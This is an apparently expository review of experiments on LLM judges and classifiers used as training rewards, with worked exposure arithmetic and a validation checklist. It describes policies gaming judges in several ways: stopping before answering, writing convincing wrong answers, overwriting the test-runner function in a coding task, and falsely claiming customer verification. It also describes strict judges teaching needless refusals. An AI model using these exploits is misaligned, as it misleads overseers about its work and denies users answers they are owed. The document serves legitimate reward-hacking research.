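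Rule-based checkers need similar tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a procedure that runs a suspect checker and a stricter one on the same outputs and records where they disagree. This can catch errors such as a maths checker grading the first number in a response instead of the final answer.

### A short run against the judge alone

Tiwari and colleagues then trained policies with a judge's score as the only reward. Each policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

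Training against a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork judge raised the average score from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Against the Qwen judge, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to say it would solve the problem and then stop, so there was no error for the judge to find. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the two runs as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. They had also used the judges' gradients to search for text that raises scores. The Qwen judge had been the most resistant to that search, although it failed completely in training.

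They then reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, using the policy trained against the Skywork judge. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, but rewording reduced the trained policy's score to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on style. Training had probably moved the policy towards a style that ordinary solutions did not contain, because the larger Skywork judge's scores had hardly changed when they reworded those solutions. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it can't reflect much better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

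The experiment used one small policy and a narrow set of problems it could hardly ever solve, so it could raise its reward almost only by convincing the judge. When Cheng and colleagues trained on problems that were easier for their policy, accuracy improved before the policy began to exploit the judge. A fairer trial would use problems the policy sometimes solves and add a control run that rewards correct answers, as Wang did. Without a control, a trainer can't tell whether flat accuracy comes from the judge or from the rest of the set-up.

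A short training run that shows no exploitation of the judge is weaker evidence than one that does. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy took about 450 iterations to exploit the fine-tuned judge, so a trial of 200 iterations would have ended before the problem appeared.

### Which flaw the policy will find

Huang and colleagues' results were puzzling because the policy exploited the more accurate judge but not the original, even though the original also passed many empty answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this by measuring the policy as well as the judge. A flaw can earn a reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. A flaw's *exposure* is the rate at which the policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it, both measured before training. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in each training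 step gives the expected number of times per step that the judge will reward the flaw.

Lyu and colleagues trained on 32 problems per step with 8 answers each, or 256 answers. Here is the calculation for two invented flaws.

| | Share of answers with the flaw | Share of those that the judge accepts | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 0.5% | 60% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.77 |
| Flaw B | 2% | 30% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 1.54 |

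Flaw B gets past the judge twice as often as flaw A, because the policy produces it four times as often and the judge accepts it half as often when it appears. A test of the judge alone would make flaw A look more dangerous, because it would measure only the acceptance rate.

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues had to vary how often the policy produced each flaw without changing the judge. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced the 14 known kinds of flaw they studied in only 19 of 174,760 answers. So they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with flawed ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the shares so that each kind appeared once at each level. They recorded the exposures and then trained the policies for 300 steps against seven judges, with no other reward.

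Of the 33 runs that started from these policies, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw with the highest false-accept rate came first in only 6 of these runs, and the flaw that the policy produced most often came first in only 2. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took over, so flaws A and B probably wouldn't either.

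The false-accept rate, which comes from testing the judge alone, predicted which flaws a policy would exploit at all nearly as well as exposure did. Given one exploited flaw and one unexploited flaw, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false-accept rate did so 94% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, although this figure is based on four judges.

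Lyu and colleagues included the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in one of three. The starting policies were the same for both judges, so the difference came from what the judges accepted. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the flaws on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

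All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, rather than easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Group-relative training may explain this, because it gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Each accepted flaw therefore changed the policy about 2.6 times as much on hard problems, which are also where trainers most want a judge's help. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole cause.

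The same reasoning leads to a refinement. A flaw gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average answer. If p is the share of answers with the flaw, f its false-accept rate and q the judge's acceptance rate for all answers, the refined score is

p(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

With q at 0.21, flaw A scores 0.0048 and flaw B 0.0044, so B no longer leads. With q at 0.65, as on the easy problems, both scores are negative, so training should discourage both flaws. The refined score also ranked the right flaw first in all 12 runs, and it was better at identifying flaws that would stay harmless.

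In further runs, Lyu and colleagues tested predictions they had recorded in advance. In six of them, they seeded only two flaws, together making up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure was right every time. In four others, they blocked one flaw with a rule. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy exploited first in three of these runs, while the false-accept rate was wrong in all four. Blocking the leading flaw delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, so a repair achieves little if another flaw has nearly the same exposure. Exposure predicts only the first flaw to spread. In six runs, another flaw that the judge accepted more often began to spread later.

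These results come from a single small policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and flaws that Lyu and colleagues made artificially common. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were flawed. The threshold of 1.92 probably depends on how long training lasts and how large each update is. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation, so the policy might still learn to exploit a flaw below the threshold in a longer run.

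*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results that fit the same account. It describes judges with planted biases. In two settings no policy exploited the bias, and the proposed explanation is that the policies rarely produced the behaviour the bias favoured.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar audit with software tests as the scorer. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the task's usual three or so tests but failed a set of about a hundred extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later give undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and two other models showed the same pattern. The method requires a stricter checker for the sample, but no list of known flaws.

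However, the undeserved rewards did little harm. They did not increase over 400 training steps, and the model trained on the weak tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind one trained on the extra tests. An audit like this can find undeserved rewards without showing how much harm they will do.

### Carrying the audit over to a step penalty

Lyu and colleagues studied rewards for whole answers and did not test their audit on step penalties, so applying it there is an inference. For a penalty, the dangerous error is a bad step that the judge misses. To audit for this, the trainer would sort bad steps by type, then measure how often the starting policy produces each type and how often the judge misses it.

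Suppose the customer-service agent changes an account without a lookup in 10% of its rollouts. In 8%, it just makes the change, and the judge misses 5% of these violations. In the other 2%, it first falsely writes that it has verified the customer, and the judge misses 60%. With 256 rollouts per step, the judge misses about 1.0 plain violation (256 × 0.08 × 0.05) and 3.1 disguised ones (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). The penalty would discourage the plain violation much more than the disguised one, so the agent might learn to make the false statement.

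Penalties are only partly comparable to rewards, because a missed violation only avoids a penalty, and an honest lookup avoids it too. The disguised violation should therefore spread only if it has some advantage over the lookup, such as saving a step. The trainer would have to measure that advantage separately, and the threshold of 1.92 would not apply. The audit should also multiply the rate at which the judge wrongly flags each kind of good step by how often the policy takes it, because these false flags can push a weak policy into the inaction trap. All these rates describe the policy before training, and the penalty may later make the judge less accurate.

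### Validating judges of harmful responses

Trainers also use judges to teach models to refuse harmful requests. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-stage check for such judges and applies it mainly to Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmful requests, the policy's reward is one minus that probability.

Before training, trainers fix the question that the judge answers and the confidence at which they will trust its verdict. They choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of the verdicts are right on a small labelled set, which was 0.93 for a judge called Jev. They then use a larger set to check whether the judge tends to pass harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently flagged no harmless ones. Two open safety classifiers each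 missed about half of those 30, compared with the 3 or so expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. A second judge of a similar kind may therefore catch fewer of the first judge's errors than a trainer expects.

The third stage is a training run that tracks the harmful responses the judge confidently passes. Lee and colleagues measure these as a percentage of all responses to harmful requests and as a share of the harmful responses that remain. In one run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses, and those that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Their share of the remaining harmful responses rose from 14% to 18%, but only because training removed detectable harm faster than harm that Jev missed. As a percentage of all responses, confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant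 in 7.

Turning the same judge's output into a pass or fail reversed the result. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in another. One likely reason is that a response with a 45% chance of being harmful earns full marks under pass or fail but loses nearly half under the probability reward. A standard safety benchmark would not have revealed the problem, since the success rate of attacks on the model fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

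These figures rely on another model, Qwen3Guard, to identify harm. When the reward came from an open classifier instead of Jev, Qwen3Guard showed no clear change in passed harm, but a second reference model showed it doubling in one of two runs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using two reference models. As a fourth stage, they had people label 200 late responses. Only 13% of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed received a final human label of harmful. Reference models overstated these misses seven- to ninefold, although the two annotators often disagreed. Ten confidently passed responses had a final label of harmful, and even the strongest language models they tried caught at most one.

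The offline checks are cheap to repeat when the judge changes. Rescoring 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev cost $0.14 and showed almost the same weakness, with 29 confident misses and no confident false alarms. The full procedure still needs testing elsewhere. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and developed the other criteria from the same experiments, and their judges scored whole responses rather than steps.

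### A checklist

1. Measure false accepts and false rejects separately, on labelled outputs from the policy that will be trained. If the judge gives reasons, read some of them.
2. Reword good answers, break their logic, and try answers with no content. Combine the step scores exactly as training will.
3. Sample a few thousand outputs from the starting policy, mostly on hard tasks, and calculate the exposure of each flaw. A flaw that never appears in 4,000 samples probably occurs less than 0.075% of the time.
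4. Train briefly against the judge alone on tasks that the policy sometimes solves. Track true performance with a checker that gives no reward, and compare it with a run that rewards correct results.
5. Have people read a sample of what the judge confidently passes late in that run.
6. Repeat the relevant tests whenever the judge, its prompt, the starting policy or the reward formula changes.

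## What a policy learns from a judge's mistakes

Even a judge that does well in these tests will make mistakes during training. Some mistakes only slow the policy's learning, while others teach it the wrong behaviour. The effect depends largely on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the policy can learn, which the judge's overall error rate doesn't show.

### Mistakes without a pattern

Suppose a judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It passes bad work with probability a and fails good work with probability b, whatever the work contains. Good work then earns 1 − b on average and bad work earns a, so the difference between them is

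(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

With a perfect judge the difference is 1. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the difference is 0.7, so the signal is weaker but still favours good work. It favours bad work only if a + b is greater than 1.

Group-relative training also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of good work over bad is then

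(1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all work that the judge passes. This makes false accepts more costly than false rejects when the policy seldom succeeds. The table applies the formula to a policy that succeeds 5% of the time.

| Judge | Advantage of good work over bad | Compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 4.59 | 100% |
| Fails 20% of good work | 4.08 | 89% |
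| Passes 20% of bad work | 1.87 | 41% |

Since 95% of this policy's work is bad, a judge that passes a fifth of the bad work gives almost four times as many undeserved passes as deserved ones. In a small experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), false accepts also lowered scores slightly more than false rejects did. With an accurate checker, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. Random false rejects at a rate of 10% reduced this to 47.8%, and random false accepts at the same rate reduced it to 46.8%.

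Rad and colleagues conclude that random mistakes change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, provided that the policy sometimes succeeds and 1 − a − b stays positive, where a and b are the judge's two error rates. When they trained a model on Python problems, its accuracy rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), however, mistakes do lower the final accuracy if the trainer penalises the policy for moving far from the starting model, as many do, because they weaken the reward relative to that penalty. Estimating both error rates and correcting for them raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

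### Mistakes with a pattern

Now suppose the judge passes some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. A policy's genuine attempts at hard maths problems succeed 30% of the time. The judge fails 10% of right answers and passes 10% of ordinary wrong ones, so a genuine attempt earns an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The policy also occasionally writes fluent, confident answers that are always wrong, and the judge passes 60% of these.

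These convincing answers start as 2% of the policy's output. For simplicity, suppose that genuine attempts don't improve, and that each round of training multiplies each kind of answer's share by its average reward and then rescales the shares to total 1.

| Round | Convincing wrong answers | Answers the judge passes | Accuracy | False-accept rate a | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 35% | 29% | 11% | 0.79 |
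| 5 | 26% | 41% | 22% | 27% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 86% | 56% | 4% | 55% | 0.35 |

The judge passes more and more answers while accuracy collapses, yet 1 − a − b never comes close to zero. That quantity compares right answers with wrong ones, but the policy can't simply choose to be right, so its choice is between a genuine attempt that usually fails and a convincing answer that usually passes. In this example, genuine attempts would earn more only if they succeeded more than 62.5% of the time. The low starting share of convincing answers only delays their takeover, although if the judge had several such flaws, starting share would help determine which exploit spreads first, as exposure predicts.

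In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted different patterns of mistakes in an otherwise exact checker for sums with decimals and used it to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

| Planted mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Random: 20% false accepts or 50% false rejects | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Failing right answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
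| Passing answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stops at a lower level |
| Passing any answer that contains a certain polite word | Accuracy stops at a lower level |
| Passing any answer that contains a certain programming word | Accuracy collapses to near zero |

With the checker that passed near misses, the false-accept rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every rollout then earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from. The polite word did little direct harm, because the policy put it before an ordinary solution. The programming word led the policy to write code-like text and invent the result of running it, so training rewarded a habit that interfered with correct arithmetic.

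The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the false-accept rate started very low. In one comparison, training collapsed with a checker that passed near misses on only one side of the right answer. A checker that passed them on both sides made more mistakes, but it only held accuracy at a lower level.

### Higher scores without higher accuracy

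In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against a reward model, which is an imperfect learned scorer, first improved true quality and then reduced it. According to Wang's summary, the shape of this curve changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

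Wang's own experiments did not show the initial improvement. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The reward was a language model judge's estimate of whether the answer was correct. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. The table shows the larger policy's results with four of the judges on problems kept out of training. That policy's accuracy before training was 61%.

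| Source of reward | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers the judge passes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama judge, 3 billion | 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Known right answers | 65% | – |

Across all twelve pairings of policy and judge, the largest average gain in accuracy at any point was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. The last row is a control run that used the same training method but rewarded correct answers. On a larger test of 500 problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points in this control, so it could have improved with a better reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in its control, too little to distinguish from chance, so its lack of improvement under the judges may be due to the short training run.

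Accuracy during training looked more encouraging, rising at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. But Wang traced most of the rise in four of them to the policy becoming less random. Training samples answers with some randomness, and the policy learned to give its most likely answer more often. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, while the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

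The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. Of 220 that Wang and an AI assistant read, 127 used the wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. They were not longer than the wrong answers the judges caught.

Judges that were better at the start tended to be exploited less, which suggests that judge quality limited the damage. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed about half of the wrong answers, while every other judge passed at least three-quarters. Size alone did not explain the difference, because Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size were exploited much more.

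Wang also tested the theory that the pace of exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang crossed policies with judges, so that some pairings had similar gaps in capability but different judges. If the theory were right, a judge with a larger lead over the policy would take longer to fool. But in two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the theory, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's quality.

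### Making the judge answer first

A judge that reads a proposed solution may score how plausible it looks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with Qwen models that judged their own answers to school maths problems and were then trained to prefer the answers they had accepted. The main model, with 4 billion parameters, went from accepting 72% of its answers to accepting 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When training rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate stayed almost unchanged.

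Zhou first told the judge to work out the answer itself and reject the solution when unsure, but the judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and counted a pass only if the two matched. The judge had the proposed solution in both cases.

This works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge arrives at the same wrong answer. If the judge works independently, its false-accept rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The earlier version's false-accept rate of 71.9% suggests that the judge was not really working independently. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of having the judge answer first, because Zhou also replaced the judge's score with an exact match.

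The result comes from 128 problems and depends on conditions that many tasks don't meet. Each problem must have a single answer that a program can compare, and the judge's mistakes must be largely independent of the policy's. The judge must also be able to solve the problems, and few trainers have a judge as far ahead of the policy as this one. It solved 93% of the problems, while the same model, acting as the policy and prevented from reasoning at length, solved about 20%.

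In Zhou's programming experiment, a weaker judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, chose the best of 16 programs for each problem, and its acceptance rate exceeded the share that worked by 59 percentage points. Making it write its own solution first increased this gap to 64 points, but the same change reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters.

Zhou also trained policies with a stricter version of the method, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed solution. Across three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented the policies from exploiting the judge, but their accuracy stayed roughly flat.

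### Twelve rejected answers

A policy can learn to stop doing something it does well if the judge wrongly rejects it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs in which models with 7 and 8 billion parameters either answered a factual question or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The main judges were open models of similar size that did not see the right answers.

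At their normal threshold, these judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In one set of 750 training questions, the Llama policy correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still named almost all the capitals of present-day countries.

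The policy could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

To find the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts that accepted about as many answers as a correct answer key would. They then changed only the twelve verdicts on former-state capitals. When the list accepted all twelve, the trained policy refused 5% of the other former-state capitals, and when it rejected all twelve, the policy refused 90%. Each condition had only three runs, but the results did not overlap (0–13% and 79–100%).

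The usual measurements barely showed this loss. The policies refused 6–8% of ordinary test questions regardless of which verdicts they had trained on, and their average reward, measured against the answer key, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4. Strict judges mainly changed which questions the policy refused, and caused no more refusals overall than equally strict random rejections.

The next table compares four thresholds for the same judge and the Llama policy, with 1 − a − b calculated from the measured error rates.

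| Answers the judge accepts | False-accept rate a | False-reject rate b | 1 − a − b | Former-state capitals refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0% |
| 64% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 42% |
| 49% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 88% |
| 37% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 98% |

The most lenient and the strictest settings have similar values of 1 − a − b but opposite effects on the capitals. One reason is that the policy has an option the judge can't affect. "I don't know" always earns 0.5, so a policy whose answer is right with probability p does better by answering only if

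p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a > 0.5.

With a perfect judge, the policy should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the judge rejects 38% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the policy has to be 81% sure. If the judge rejects more than half of the right answers to some kind of question, the policy shouldn't answer that kind even when it is certain, which is another form of the inaction trap.

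False rejects spread across all question types can also have this effect. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers because their wording did not match. The Llama policy then refused 70% of new questions, and the other policy refused every question in four of six runs. Random false rejects may only delay learning when the reward for every option depends on the judge, but they can change the final behaviour when doing nothing earns a guaranteed reward.

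The policies also refused more questions than this arithmetic requires. In a stricter version of the fixed list, rejecting only four of the twelve answers made the Llama policy refuse 85% of questions about the capitals of former states, up from 31% when none were rejected. It apparently learned a general rule about former states from a few examples.

Neither a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, nor a small judge that could see the right answers caused this loss. Yue and Vance also tested a method that needed no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. They then rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". On average, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and the policies refused to answer for only about one in ten of the capitals they knew. The method did worse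 when a policy was often confidently wrong, so a trainer needs some labelled questions to choose how many samples must agree.

### Panels that share a fault

Judges often make the same mistakes. If three judges each passed 20% of bad answers and their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of bad answers would pass all three. Zhou used judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to score wrong answers from the trained policy. In the run with the smallest effect, 55% of these answers passed all three judges, only slightly less than the 57% that the strictest judge passed. Over three runs, an average of 65% passed all three.

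Zhou also trained a policy with the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward. The share of its wrong answers that all three judges passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a larger judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Suppose each judge on a panel is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. Then a more plausible answer is at least as likely to pass the panel under any voting rule where an extra vote to pass can't turn a pass into a fail. If a policy learns to write wrong answers that every judge is almost certain to pass, even requiring a unanimous vote won't stop them.

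Real judges may have less in common than the proof assumes. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge seldom fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges did so more often. A panel may therefore help when its members differ, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they do.

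Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance trained two policies with the majority verdict of five judges, which was as strict as their strictest single judges. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and the policies refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The panel was still better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could be made more lenient and still accept no more wrong answers than a single judge of medium strictness. At that setting it rejected two to four of the twelve, compared with four to eight for the single judges, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

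### Needless refusals from safety rewards

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) notes that training a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how the reward can cause this. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on harmless and dangerous questions about images, using a reward that checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals.

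A much larger model then judged that 42.6% of the smallest model's responses and 18.3% of the largest model's exploited the reward. On questions near the boundary between safe and unsafe, the figure for the smallest model rose to 48.1%. The main exploit was needless refusal, although the counts also include others, such as invented details about an image.

Checking responses for keywords from a reference answer reduced exploitation to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Yao and colleagues then added a second keyword check, meant to reward evidence from the image. Exploitation rose slightly at every model size, because a response could mention likely objects without describing what the image showed.

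These rewards were hand-written, so the study shows what happens when refusing gets a higher reward than a good answer, but not whether training with a learned safety judge would lead a model to refuse whole categories of requests. Yue and Vance tried to set up a test of this. Their judges rejected some harmless answers, but the rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so Yue and Vance did not train any models on the task.

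*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses competing rewards to train a model to look for a harmless reading of an ambiguous request before refusing. The trained model refused less often than models with standard safety training and still gave safe answers.

### Why some mistakes spread

The results on false accepts and false rejects seem to conflict. Egashira and colleagues found that false accepts that followed a pattern did lasting damage, while false rejects only delayed learning. Yue and Vance found that accepting wrong answers mostly affected those same questions, while false rejects made the policy lose a whole category.

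Yue and Vance measured how far different mistakes spread by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions. A value of 0 means the policy learned nothing that carried over to new questions.

| Judge's mistake | Effect that carries over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of each kind of question | 0.04 |
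| Accepts particular wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

False rejects and false accepts both appear near the top and near the bottom. Yue and Vance also tested directly whether false rejects spread further, and found no reliable difference. It matters more whether the policy can identify the questions to which a mistake applies. It can't use a wrong date for one battle to answer questions about another, but it can write a long answer to any question or detect that a question concerns a former state. The exploits in Wang's experiments must have been reusable too, since the judges passed more answers to problems the policy had never seen.

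The effect also depends on what else the policy can do when the judge rejects a correct answer. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected correct answers in one format, the policy could write the same answer in another. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when the judge kept rejecting correct answers about former states, the policy could only give a wrong answer or say "I don't know".

Training also tends to raise the false-accept rate and lower the false-reject rate, because the policy moves towards work that the judge wrongly passes and away from work that the judge wrongly fails. Since the policy stops doing the good work that the judge used to reject, a trainer who sees fewer false rejects may wrongly conclude that the judge has improved.

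### What this means for a judge of steps

These experiments scored whole answers, so applying their results to individual steps is an inference. Suppose a judge wrongly penalises the customer-service agent whenever it looks up a business account. If another tool finds the same account without a penalty, the agent can switch tools with little loss. If there is no other tool, the agent may learn to turn business customers away. If business customers make up only 2% of cases, the overall success rate will hardly change.

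A trainer who audits the judge's false rejects for each kind of good step should therefore also check what the agent could do instead. Even a low overall rate of false rejects can remove a category, as twelve verdicts among 750 questions did. Yue and Vance suggest counting how often the judge rejects answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, which requires few labels. With strict judges, this count predicted fairly well which kinds of question the Llama policy would later refuse (rank correlation 0.65), but it hardly did so at a more lenient threshold (0.14). Trainers therefore still need to check refusals by category after training.

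False accepts are most worrying for steps the agent can reuse in any conversation. A false claim that it has verified the customer is more likely to spread than a mistake about one customer's address. Making the judge answer first could help when a step has a single checkable result. For example, the judge could work out which account the agent should open, then compare account numbers. This would be much harder for a step such as calming an angry customer, where many replies could be equally good.

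## Penalising actions with a learned classifier

A fixed program can check whether the customer-service agent looked up an account before changing it, but not whether the agent misled a customer about a refund. To penalise that, the trainer needs a classifier, a model that has learned to judge whether an action is forbidden. Any such classifier misses some violations and flags some innocent actions, so the trainer has to know how many mistakes the classifier can make before the penalty stops working.

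### When an imperfect penalty deters

Suppose a violation earns g more than the honest alternative before any penalty. The classifier flags a share d of violations (its detection rate) and a share f of honest actions (its false-reject rate), and each flag costs the policy P. On average a violation loses dP and an honest action loses fP, so honesty pays better when

P(d − f) > g.

The bracket equals 1 − a − b in the notation of the previous section, because d is 1 minus the false-accept rate a, and f is the false-reject rate b. A high detection rate is not enough if the classifier also flags many honest actions. If it flags 95% of violations and 90% of honest actions, a penalty of 1 makes the expected penalty for a violation only 0.05 higher than for an honest action.

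In the coding task that Wong and colleagues study, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. A policy that redefines the function that runs the tests can collect the full 3.5 without solving the problem. Around the time this cheating becomes common, honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so they earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. The gain from cheating, g, is therefore 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95. The penalty for each flag is 3.

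Wong and colleagues simulated classifiers whose mistakes had no pattern by flipping true labels at random. With 90% accuracy, d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so

cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80,

honest work earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.40 and honest work 0.65, so cheating again earns the higher reward. The table repeats the calculation for a language model judge and a probe from the same study, using their error rates before training. The last column gives the penalty above which honest work would earn more.

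| Classifier | d | f | Cheating earns | Honest work earns | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.05 | No penalty is enough |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 0.67 | 0.04 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 3.1 |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.26 | 4.7 |

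The training results only partly fit this arithmetic. Among the simulated classifiers, higher accuracy went with less cheating and better programs, as expected. Most runs against the real judge and the real probe ended in cheating. The arithmetic explains some of this, since by these figures neither penalty was large enough, although the judge's came close. But the simulated classifier with 70% accuracy should have deterred cheating less than the real judge or probe, and it did at least as well as both. The pattern of the classifiers' mistakes must have mattered too, as it did in the experiments on judges that reward answers.

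An average success rate also hides the hard problems. If R is the reward for a correct answer and p the chance of an honest success, then g = R(1 − p). When the penalty equals R, as it does here, the condition becomes

d − f > 1 − p.

If a classifier is 90% accurate and its errors are random, honest attempts earn more than cheating on average only on problems where the policy solves more than 20% of its honest attempts. On a problem the policy never solves, cheating earns an average of 0.80 and an honest failure earns 0.20. Group-relative training compares rollouts of the same problem, so cheating can become more common on hard problems even while the penalty deters it on the others. A penalty above 3.75 would deter it on the hard problems too.

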